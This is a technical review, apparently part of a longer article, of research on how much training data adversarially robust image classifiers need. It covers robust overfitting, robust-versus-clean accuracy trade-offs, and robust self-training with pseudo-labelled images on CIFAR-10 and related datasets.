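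When every input coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier can undo the attack by rounding non-negative coordinates to +1 and negative ones to −1 before it computes the score. An attacker with a budget below 1 can push a +1 down to 0.1, but not below zero, so rounding restores the original input exactly. Robust accuracy then equals clean accuracy, and one example is enough for both. Rounding fails in the Gaussian task because the coordinates there can take any value, so the classifier cannot distinguish a shifted input from an unshifted one.

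Later theory supports this dependence on the data. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) derives the best achievable rate for the Gaussian task. The excess error over that of the best possible robust classifier shrinks in proportion to d/n, with a factor that depends on how far apart the classes remain, relative to the noise, after the attack. In the worked case, the attacker moves each coordinate of the class means from 1 to 0.75, which removes a quarter of the separation. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, notes that an attack cannot increase this separation, so robust learning needs at least as many examples as ordinary learning.

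Xiong and colleagues also describe results that limit the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, for linear classifiers, the gap in sample complexity grows with the dimension when the attack budget is close to the distance between the classes, and vanishes when the classes are much further apart. Cullina and colleagues found that the standard distribution-independent upper bound on sample size for linear classifiers is the same with and without an ℓp attacker. Neither result contradicts the Gaussian theorem, since two problems can have the same worst-case bound and still differ greatly on particular data. But the results mean that the Gaussian proof can't simply be applied to photographs, so the evidence for photographs has to come from experiments.

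### Training on parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They kept the classes balanced, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They trained with several perturbation budgets and tested with 20 steps of PGD, also at several budgets. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best result to measure what each amount of data allowed rather than how one particular model performed.

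On all three datasets, the networks needed considerably more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. SVHN, by far the largest of the three, is the most informative. Clean accuracy levelled off there well before robust accuracy did, so a dataset can be large enough for ordinary training but still too small for adversarial training.

The researchers also tried the equivalent of rounding. Most pixels in an MNIST image are nearly black or nearly white, so the data resemble the Bernoulli model. They replaced the network's first layer with a fixed one that computes max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)) for each pixel value x. An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most ε, which leaves both outputs at zero. With this layer, the networks needed far fewer images to become robust, and ordinary training came close to the best robust accuracy then known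 at ε = 0.1. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. The theory predicted both outcomes, so this experiment is the paper's best support for it.

Xiong and colleagues describe another test, in which Ding and colleagues altered the images without changing how many there were. Smoothing MNIST images lowered robust accuracy, while saturating CIFAR-10 images (pushing their pixel values towards the extremes) raised it. Clean accuracy stayed the same in both cases.

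CIFAR-10 showed the clearest sign of a data shortage. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network until it classified the training images almost perfectly under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, the best published figure in 2018 but about 50 points lower than in training. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it failed to generalise mainly on attacked images. On MNIST, by contrast, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to the training figure.

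The gap on CIFAR-10 shows that the network was large enough to fit the data and that the attack didn't make the training images impossible to classify. It doesn't prove that more images would have closed the gap, because a better training method might also have worked with the same 50,000.

### Robust accuracy that falls during training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that part of the gap does come from how long the network trains. People usually train ordinary networks for as long as is practical, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving even after the network has memorised the training set. Rice and colleagues found that this pattern does not hold in adversarial training.

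Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% soon after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They named this robust overfitting.

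They found the same pattern on all four main datasets. The table gives test accuracies at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy, and the average over the last five epochs for comparison.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best epoch | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
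| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would have missed the drop. The ImageNet row is less reliable because Rice and colleagues produced it by continuing to train a model that others had released, and its accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

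With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, the decline was smaller, from 71.6% to 68.9%. TRADES and adversarial training with FGSM also overfitted. The FGSM result is different from the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw, in which the network overfits to FGSM's own examples. Running PGD on the training images can reveal that problem, whereas robust overfitting doesn't show up on the training images and appears under the same attack used in training.

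Changing the learning rate schedule didn't help much. With smoother schedules, robust accuracy changed more gradually but still declined, and its peak was lower than with a single sudden drop in the learning rate. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy throughout training, but it still declined after its peak. A network twice as wide as the WRN-28-10 peaked at 58.2% and ended at 51.2%.

### Stopping early

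The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the best epoch. Choosing that epoch by its test accuracy would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and measured robust accuracy on those. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18, the epoch chosen this way had 53.1% robust test accuracy. The best epoch had 53.3%, so the small validation set was sufficient.

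This changed the interpretation of several years of research. Under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used to evaluate TRADES, Mądry's original method with early stopping scored 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. In Rice and colleagues' own runs, under a slightly stronger attack, the original method was ahead on both measures, with 56.8% robust and 86.1% clean accuracy at its best epoch, compared with 55.0% and 84.1% for TRADES. The recipe published for TRADES stopped soon after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues trained it for the full 200 epochs, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress had come from stopping at the right time. (They picked the best epochs in this comparison on the test set, as Zhang and colleagues had, which slightly flatters both methods.)

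### Five alternatives to early stopping

Rice and colleagues then tested whether standard cures for overfitting could replace early stopping. They trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tuned the strength of each cure:

- ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation add a penalty on large weights to the loss.
- Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. The best square was 14 pixels wide.
- Mixup blends two images and their labels in random proportions.
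- The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images from a collection called TinyImages, with labels assigned by an ordinary classifier. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the added images.

| Method | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best epoch | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 images | 53.3% | 53.1% (chosen epoch) | 81.8% | 81.8% (chosen epoch) |
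| ℓ1 regularisation | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 53.6% | 44.8% | 85.1% | 84.3% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% | 76.7% |
| Extra pseudo-labelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 82.8% | 77.0% |

The paper also gives 48.6% for the final robust accuracy under ℓ2 regularisation, but the decline of 8.8 points that it reports fits 44.8%.

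Training to the end with any of these methods was no better than stopping early. Weak penalties left the overfitting in place, and strong ones restricted the network so much that it did badly on both training and test images. Cutout and mixup reduced the decline in robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues combined either of them with early stopping, robust accuracy was about the same as with early stopping alone, although cutout's best epoch had a clean accuracy almost 2 points higher. Later researchers have tried stronger image operations.

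The extra images were the exception. The network trained with them had 6.5 points more robust accuracy and 1 point more clean accuracy than the network trained without them, comparing each at its best epoch. The figures for the end of training are misleading because robust accuracy fluctuated over a range of almost 10 points without a clear downward trend. With 10,000 test images, chance accounts for only about half a point, so the fluctuations reflect real differences in the network from one epoch to another. It is therefore still necessary to select an epoch, even though the steady decline has mostly gone.

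The comparison is not perfectly even because an epoch with the added images takes twice as much computation. But longer training without extra images reduced robust accuracy, so computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Only the remedy that added new images substantially raised peak robust accuracy, as expected if the network had too little data.

### Is it only a shortage of data?

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared training curves on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and found severe robust overfitting at the larger budgets but only mild overfitting at 2/255. In the Gaussian task, the number of examples needed grows as ε², so a budget of 8/255 would need 16 times as many as 2/255. The curves fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because a larger budget also makes training harder in other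 ways.

Other explanations for robust overfitting concern how the network learns from the images it has. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, and cites studies that attribute it to memorisation of particular training examples and to sharp loss landscapes, in which a small change to the weights greatly increases the loss. Early stopping and averaging the weights over many training steps only partly reduce the overfitting. Some of these explanations are compatible with a shortage of data, since a network with more images has less opportunity to memorise each one.

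A shortage of data may not be the only cause of robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports eliminating it without new images by giving the attack a different objective from the training loss. The attack tries to make the score of some wrong class exceed the score of the right one by as much as possible. If that result holds up, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training is at least partly due to the objective. Preventing this decline does not necessarily close the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, however. Early stopping also prevents the decline, but Rice and colleagues' early-stopped networks still misclassified over 40% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images.

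More data may also help little if the network is too small. Xiong and colleagues describe a proof by Li and colleagues that networks of a common type can need a size exponential in the dimension of the data to generalise robustly, even when a straight boundary separates the classes. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also treats limits on what a network can represent as a separate difficulty from the greater need for labelled examples.

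## How a shortage of data costs clean accuracy

The √d gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved concerns robust accuracy, and it doesn't explain why clean accuracy falls, because in their task a learner classifies clean inputs almost perfectly after a single example. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that adversarial training can also need more examples than ordinary training to reach high clean accuracy. If so, a small training set could lower clean accuracy even when the task itself doesn't force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

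*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analyses a linear regression problem in which one predictor makes no errors on either clean or perturbed inputs. It shows that adding correctly labelled perturbed examples can still raise the clean error.

### Correct examples that make a fit worse

In noiseless linear regression, each input x is a list of numbers and its target is y = x·θ*, where θ* is a fixed list of true weights. The clean error of a fitted θ is the average squared difference between x·θ and y. The attacker can only change inputs in ways that leave the target the same, so θ* also gives the correct target for every perturbed input.

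When there are more weights than examples, many different θ fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm estimator picks the shortest:

θ̂ = the θ with the smallest ‖θ‖₂ that satisfies Xθ = y

Here each row of X is a training input and y lists the targets. The estimator leaves the weights at zero in any direction about which the data give no information. It is a simple model of a large neural network, for which training also finds one of many possible ways to fit the data.

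Suppose the true weights are (4, 0, 4). The input coordinates have mean zero and vary independently, and the first two have variances 1 and 9. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 4. Ordinary fitting gets the third weight right and leaves the other two at zero, so its clean error is 1 × (4 − 0)² + 9 × (0 − 0)² = 16.

The input (1, 1, 0) also has target 4, so it is a perturbation of the training example that preserves the target. To fit this input too, the first two weights must add up to 4, and the pair with the smallest norm is (2, 2). The clean error is now 1 × (4 − 2)² + 9 × (0 − 2)² = 40. The extra example halved the error in the first weight to 2 but introduced an error of 2 in the second, where the inputs vary much more.

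The new fit is more robust than the ordinary one. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and an attacker can add c(1, 1, −1), a multiple of the difference between the two examples, for any c between −1 and 1. The ordinary fit then has a robust error of about 57.5. The attack doesn't change the new fit's predictions, so its robust error equals its clean error, 40. Robust error has fallen and clean error has risen, as in adversarial training on images, although θ* has zero clean error and zero robust error.

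A shortage of labelled data causes this error. One more labelled example in another unseen direction would fix both weights at their true values, and the fit with the perturbed example would then have no error.

### When an extra example does harm

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the true weights on the two unseen directions, with a positive sum, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the variances there. A correct extra example along (1, 1) raises the clean error exactly when

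λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

For true weights of 4 and 0, this condition reduces to λ₂ > 3λ₁, which the variances of 1 and 9 satisfy. If both variances were 1, the same example would have lowered the error from 16 to 8.

The general theorem in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* divides the weights that ordinary fitting misses into a part v, which the extra examples supply, and a part w, which is still missing afterwards. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, fitting the extra examples lowers the clean error by

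vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The second term can be negative, because learning v but not w may shift errors into directions where the inputs vary more. In the worked example, v = (2, 2) and w = (2, −2). The first term is 40 and the second is −64, so the error rises by 24.

Extra examples are harmless under any of three conditions:

- The inputs vary equally in all directions. Since v and w are perpendicular, the second term is then zero.
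- The clean and extra examples together determine every weight, so w is zero.
- There is one extra example, and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ, such as one of the coordinate axes in the worked case.

The harm therefore arises because the estimator weights all directions equally when it chooses the shortest θ, while the clean error gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary more. The error can rise a lot only if θ* is also considerably longer than the ordinary fit, meaning that the true rule is more complicated than the simple one that fits the clean examples.

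A staircase-shaped target illustrates that last condition. It rises by one at each whole number and is flat in between, and nearly all inputs lie at the left edge of a step. A cubic spline fitted to the clean examples with as little bending as possible is a straight line, which is almost right for most inputs. Perturbed examples lie slightly to the right of the clean ones at the same height, so fitting them as well flattens the curve at each step. The curve then leaves the last step in the training data in the wrong direction and misses the steps beyond it.

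When the staircase had ten steps and the clean examples came from the first five, adding a single perturbed example near the end of the known range greatly increased the error. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in a version with perturbed examples along each step, the ratio of the augmented fit's error to the ordinary fit's error grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps. They also built an example with an estimator that minimises the sum of absolute weights, so the effect isn't limited to estimators that minimise Euclidean length.

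### A remedy that needs no new labels

One possible fix in the staircase example is to keep the straight line's overall direction while adding the flat steps. Robust self-training does something similar. It trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples, uses that model to pseudo-label unlabelled inputs, and then runs adversarial training on both sets.

The linear version searches only weights that fit the labelled examples and give predictions that no allowed perturbation can change. Among these, it selects the weights whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the worked case, the first two weights must still add to 4. The ordinary model set both to zero, so the average squared difference from its predictions is 1 × θ₁² + 9 × θ₂². This is smallest at (3.6, 0.4), where the clean error is 1 × 0.4² + 9 × 0.4² = 1.6.

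| Fit | First two weights | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0) | 16 | 57.5 |
| With the perturbed example | (2, 2) | 40 | 40 |
| With the perturbed example and unlabelled inputs | (3.6, 0.4) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pseudo-labels are poor here because the model that produced them has an error of 16. The improvement comes from the unlabelled inputs themselves, which show that changing the second weight affects predictions far more than changing the first by the same amount.

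Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model that supplied the pseudo-labels. Its robust error also equals its clean error, and robust error can't be lower than clean error. The result holds for any ordinary model that fits the labelled data exactly, not just the minimum-norm one.

The guarantee has a geometric explanation. Here the distance between two models is the root of the average squared difference between their predictions. Robust self-training moves from the ordinary model to the nearest point on a flat surface (a line in the worked case) that also contains θ*. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the ordinary model to θ* equals the squared distance from the ordinary model to that point plus the squared distance from that point to θ* (16 = 14.4 + 1.6 in the worked case). The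 model from robust self-training is therefore never farther from θ* than the ordinary model is.

The proof assumes exact labels, a linear target, perturbations that never change the target, and enough unlabelled inputs to determine Σ exactly. With noisy labels, θ* might not fit the training data, in which case it would not lie on the surface. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data can eliminate the trade-off outside this setting.

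### Both accuracies on CIFAR-10

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* also reports tests of the idea on neural networks. Raghunathan and colleagues trained small WRN-40-2 networks on all of CIFAR-10 and on random subsets of it, with low attack budgets. The networks fitted both the clean and the attacked training images almost perfectly. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, as expected if a shortage of data causes the gap.

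For robust self-training, they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs. The results on the full training set are averages of two runs:

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.63% | near 0% |
| Adversarial | 1/255 | 94.15% | 85.59% |
| Robust self-training | 1/255 | 95.58% | 88.74% |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 92.69% | 77.87% |
| Robust self-training | 2/255 | 95.15% | 83.50% |

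At both budgets, robust self-training more than recovered the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost. It helped most when labels were scarce, with robust accuracy about 15 points higher than adversarial training's on small subsets and about 5 points higher on larger ones. The comparison with the ordinary network is less fair, because that network was not trained on unlabelled images.

The tests at the usual budget of 8/255 used a larger network, a WRN-28-10, and included an ordinary model with the same unlabelled images:

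| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, Mądry's method | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, Mądry's method | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

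Robust self-training raised both accuracies for both methods. With Mądry's method, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. The robust gain probably exaggerates the effect of the data, because the baseline matches the figures that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, before early stopping was common. Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with early stopping and no extra data, had 86.1% clean accuracy and 56.8% robust accuracy under a similar attack. Compared with that model, the robust gain would be less than 2 points and the clean gain almost 6.

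Part of the clean gain may also come from a difference in the loss. Robust self-training gave half the weight to unaltered images, while Mądry's method trains only on perturbed ones. This difference doesn't affect the comparison at 1/255 and 2/255, where both methods gave equal weight to clean and perturbed images. At 8/255, the TRADES gains of 5.7 points in clean accuracy and 7.7 in robust accuracy are better evidence for the effect of the data, because TRADES already includes a term for clean images and its published recipe stopped early.

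Two rows of the table show the pseudo-labels and the attack used separately. Ordinary self-training, which uses the pseudo-labels without any attack, produced no robustness. Robust consistency training trains the model to keep its predictions on unlabelled images the same under attack, without using the ordinary model's predictions as labels. It was slightly more robust than TRADES and slightly less accurate on clean images. Only the runs that combined the pseudo-labels with the attack improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training without extra images.

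The trade-off remained at 8/255. When all three networks were trained with the same unlabelled images, the ordinary one was 4.6 points more accurate on clean images than the better of the two robust ones.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image. Training on the worst of ten random transformations didn't reduce clean accuracy, which was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Robust accuracy was 73.9%. Robust self-training, which pulls the model towards an ordinarily trained one, raised clean accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy to 75.1%.

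### A gap that widens before it narrows

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, as training data increase, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and standard models can widen before it shrinks, and that it never closes if the attack is strong enough.

The simplest version of their main task is Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task with a mean of μ in every coordinate for class +1 and noise of standard deviation σ. The loss is linear, −y(w·x), so it keeps falling as the score for the correct class grows. Each weight must stay between −W and W because training would otherwise enlarge the weights forever.

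Let u be the average of yx over the training examples in one coordinate. Ordinary training sets the weight to W if u is positive and to −W if it is negative. Adversarial training chooses the weight w that maximises uw − ε|w|. This gives the same weight as ordinary training when |u| is larger than ε, but a weight of zero when |u| is smaller, because with any other weight the attack would subtract more than the feature adds.

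The preprint's formula for the robust weight is wrong when u lies between 0 and ε. It gives −W, but the correct weight is zero. For example, with u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, a weight of −1 scores −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which is worse than the score of 0 for a zero weight. Correcting the formula halves the gap between the two models in the Gaussian task but doesn't change when the gap widens or narrows.

The table gives the average score for the correct class on unaltered inputs, which is the negative of the linear loss. It uses the corrected weights for a single coordinate with μ = 1, σ = 2 and W = 1. The best possible score is 1.

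| Training examples | Ordinary | Robust, ε = 0.9 | Robust, ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At ε = 0.9, the gap between the ordinary and robust models grows from 0.03 with one example to about 0.39 with 24, then shrinks towards zero. Adding data never harms the robust model here. The gap widens because the ordinary model improves faster, and it narrows once the ordinary model has little room left to improve.

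Chen and colleagues proved that, when ε is below μ, the gap keeps widening at least until the number of examples reaches

(σ/μ)² × max{ 3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) }

This is about 18 in the worked example. It grows without limit as ε approaches μ, and when ε is above μ, the gap widens at every sample size. Someone who sees only the widening part of the curve therefore can't tell whether more data will eventually close the gap.

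The same pattern could explain the MNIST result of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only when the training set was large enough. The match is imperfect, because their robust models had higher clean accuracy than ordinary ones when trained on the smallest subsets, which the theorem rules out in the Gaussian task.

Chen and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a version of Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model, though the gap oscillates around a smooth curve. A linear classifier can't undo the attack by rounding, so if the gap in the Bernoulli model persists with unlimited data, the restriction to linear classifiers may be the cause. The paper's conclusion that the trade-off is "provably unavoidable for existing adversarial training frameworks" is much too broad. By its own theorem, the gap vanishes with unlimited data even in the Gaussian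 task whenever ε is below μ.

### When more data makes the robust model worse

A widening gap is compatible with a robust model that keeps improving. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked whether extra data can make the robust model itself worse on clean inputs. For the Gaussian task with linear loss, they reported three regimes:

- Against a weak attack, the clean loss falls with every added example.
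- Against a medium attack, with ε a little below μ, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again.
- Against a strong attack, with ε at least μ, the loss rises with more data, except perhaps at the very beginning.

The proof relies on the mistaken formula for the robust weight, and the medium regime disappears once the formula is corrected. For any ε below μ, more examples bring u closer to μ, making it more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε. The robust weight is therefore right more often and wrong less often, so the clean loss keeps falling as examples are added. The strong regime remains for ε above μ. In the last column of the table, the score rises at first and then declines to almost nothing, because a precise estimate of the mean shows that the attack can reverse the feature.

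The medium regime does appear in a simulation that doesn't use the formula. Min and colleagues replaced the linear loss with the share of inputs misclassified, used a single cut-off between the two classes as the classifier, and set μ and σ to 1. For ε up to 0.5, the clean error fell as the training set grew, after the first few examples. For ε between 0.7 and 1.0, it rose and then fell, and for larger ε it kept rising. The last result makes sense because the best robust strategy once ε exceeds μ is to put every input in the same class, which gives a clean error of 50%.

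In their test of support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that seek a wide margin between classes, more data did harm at a smaller budget. With two input coordinates, each with μ = 1, it raised the test loss at ε = 0.7. The budget at which more data starts to hurt thus depends on the loss and the classifier as well as on the data.

Min and colleagues also proved that more data can hurt in a task where error is measured by misclassification. The inputs form two parallel rows of points, with class +1 a distance μ above a horizontal axis and class −1 the same distance below it. The classifier is a boundary that can have a different height at each column, and it stays on the axis except where the training data require it to move. The clean error is always zero if ε is below 2μ, but it rises with every training example if ε is between 2μ and 1/2, because making the classifier robust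 at a training point pushes the boundary past the point opposite it.

This construction is a poor guide to ordinary image classification. The boundary starts on the axis, where it already separates the classes perfectly, so training data cannot improve it. In the harmful regime, the attacker can also move an input past a real member of the other class. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that the closest images of different classes were separated by almost seven times the usual attack budget.

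### What carries over from linear models

In linear regression with noise, the gap can widen while the error falls. Chen and colleagues fitted a single slope to targets equal to x plus normal noise of standard deviation 1. With normally distributed x, the gap (the robust fit's error minus the ordinary fit's) rose as they added examples, up to 20, even at ε = 0.05. But it started far below zero, so the robust fit was much better at first. With one example, the ordinary slope is y/x, which can be enormous when x is close to zero. Adversarial training prevents that by favouring small slopes.

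Min and colleagues measured the robust fit's own error in a regression of the same kind. With normally distributed inputs, more data reduced this error when the attack budget ε was small, but increased it once ε passed a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. When x was instead 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5, the threshold was between 4.0 and 7.0. They suggested that the Poisson inputs tolerate larger attacks because distinct values are at least 1 apart, while normally distributed inputs become more crowded as data are added.

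In noisy regression, adversarial training can raise clean error even with unlimited data. For the normally distributed inputs and ε = 0.5, the slope that minimises the adversarial loss over the whole population is about 0.52, although the true slope is 1. This raises the clean squared error from 1 to about 1.23. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, characterised the trade-off between clean and robust error exactly for linear regression with many weights. It depends on the number of examples per input dimension and improves as that number rises. More data can thus reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes from estimation, but not the part caused by the noise and the attack.

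It is hard to tell which regime a deep network is in. In the Gaussian task, the regime depends on how ε compares with the class mean of a single coordinate. A single pixel carries very little information about what a photograph shows, so an ε of 8/255 might exceed the class mean for many pixels. But a deep network combines pixels into features such as edges and shapes, and an attack that overwhelms each pixel's average signal does not necessarily overwhelm those features.

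Raghunathan and colleagues objected that the strong regime involves perturbations large enough to change the true answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* made a similar objection to the constructed task of Tsipras and colleagues. An attack of 8/255 on a photograph rarely changes what people see in it, so the strong regime describes CIFAR-10 poorly.

The CIFAR-10 experiments are more direct evidence, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Min and colleagues trained a deep network. Raghunathan and colleagues measured the shrinking gap only at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, where a weak regime is most likely. At 8/255, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone lowers clean accuracy by about 8 to 11 points, but they found that adding the half million pseudo-labelled images raised it for both Mądry's method and TRADES.

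## Adding unlabelled images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), before anyone proved its guarantee for linear regression. They presented it as a general procedure for any classifier and tested it on photographs and house numbers.

### The procedure

Once an ordinary classifier has given each unlabelled input x̃ a pseudo-label ỹ, robust self-training trains a new network on all the data by minimising

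Σ L_robust(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + w · Σ L_robust(θ, x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ)

The weight w sets how much a pseudo-labelled example counts compared with a labelled one. For L_robust, Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss with β = 6 and ten PGD steps.

The classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels processes only unaltered images, so it needs high clean accuracy but not robustness. The WRN-28-10 used for CIFAR-10 classified 96.0% of the test images correctly. A robust network trained on the same 50,000 images would have mislabelled about 15% of the test images.

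In practice, w results from the mix of images in each batch. Carmon and colleagues filled each batch with 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 pseudo-labelled ones. The added set was ten times as large as CIFAR-10, so each added image came up a tenth as often, giving w = 0.1. Over the whole run, training used every CIFAR-10 image about 100 times and every added image about ten times.

### Where the 500,000 images came from

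The added images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million pictures that its creators had gathered by entering keywords into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Most of the other images show nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords are a poor guide to what they do show. Carmon and colleagues therefore selected images in three stages:

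- They trained a network to recognise eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and a "none of these" class made up of a million random images whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. It distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the rest with 93.8% accuracy.
- They discarded every image within a Euclidean distance of 2000/255 of any CIFAR-10 test image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This left 65.8 million candidates.
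- For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept the 50,000 images that the network assigned to it with the most confidence.

Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90% to 95% of the selected images were relevant, but many of those picked as frogs or deer showed neither animal. They chose not to refine the selection further, because unlabelled data in other applications would contain similar errors.

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman withdrew their 80 Million Tiny Images dataset in 2020 because it contained offensive images and used derogatory terms as categories. They considered it impractical to remove the offensive material by hand because there were so many images and each was so small. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, but experiments from 2025 still use the 500,000 images selected from it.

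### Why inputs matter more than labels

A robust classifier has to classify images correctly and keep its predictions stable under attack. Learning to classify correctly requires true labels, but the KL term in TRADES can train stability without them.

Stability is also where robust networks fail most often. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that when the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is attacked, most of its errors are on images it classifies correctly when unaltered.

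A network trained only for stability can learn to make the same prediction for every image, which no attack can change but which is useless for classification. Uesato and colleagues saw this happen when they used neither pseudo-labels nor a fixed copy of the network's predictions as the target. The network learned to give all classes equal probability on the unlabelled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance even without an attack.

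Pseudo-labels can rule out that solution even when many of them are wrong. Carmon and colleagues proved this for the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, with noise of standard deviation σ = (n₀d)^(1/4) in each of the d coordinates. At this noise level, n₀ labelled examples are enough for a clean error of at most one third. Reaching any useful robust accuracy with labelled examples alone takes on the order of ε²√(n₀d) of them, up to a logarithmic factor.

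Their theorem states that, when ε²√(d/n₀) is above a fixed constant, n₀ labelled examples and

ñ ≥ 288 ε²√(n₀d)

unlabelled ones give self-training an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. The corresponding guarantee for labelled data requires 4ε²√(n₀d) examples. Self-training may therefore need up to 72 times as many inputs by these bounds, but the number doesn't grow any faster with d, and the number of labels stays at n₀.

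The proof works because mistakes in the pseudo-labels mostly weaken the signal without changing its direction. The learner multiplies each input by its pseudo-label and averages the results. Correctly labelled inputs contribute the true mean θ and wrongly labelled ones contribute −θ, so the average is γθ plus noise, where γ is the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones. Shrinking all the classifier's weights by the same factor doesn't change its predictions, so the wrong labels only make the noise larger relative to the signal. If a third of the labels are wrong, γ is 1/3, and nine times as many inputs compensate for the extra noise.

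In the earlier worked case with 10,000 coordinates, one labelled example was enough to classify 99.996% of clean inputs correctly. A learner could use that example to label four new inputs, average them and reach almost the same robust accuracy as with four labelled examples, about 99.97%. Uesato and colleagues proved more generally that, at the noise levels Schmidt and colleagues assumed, one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.

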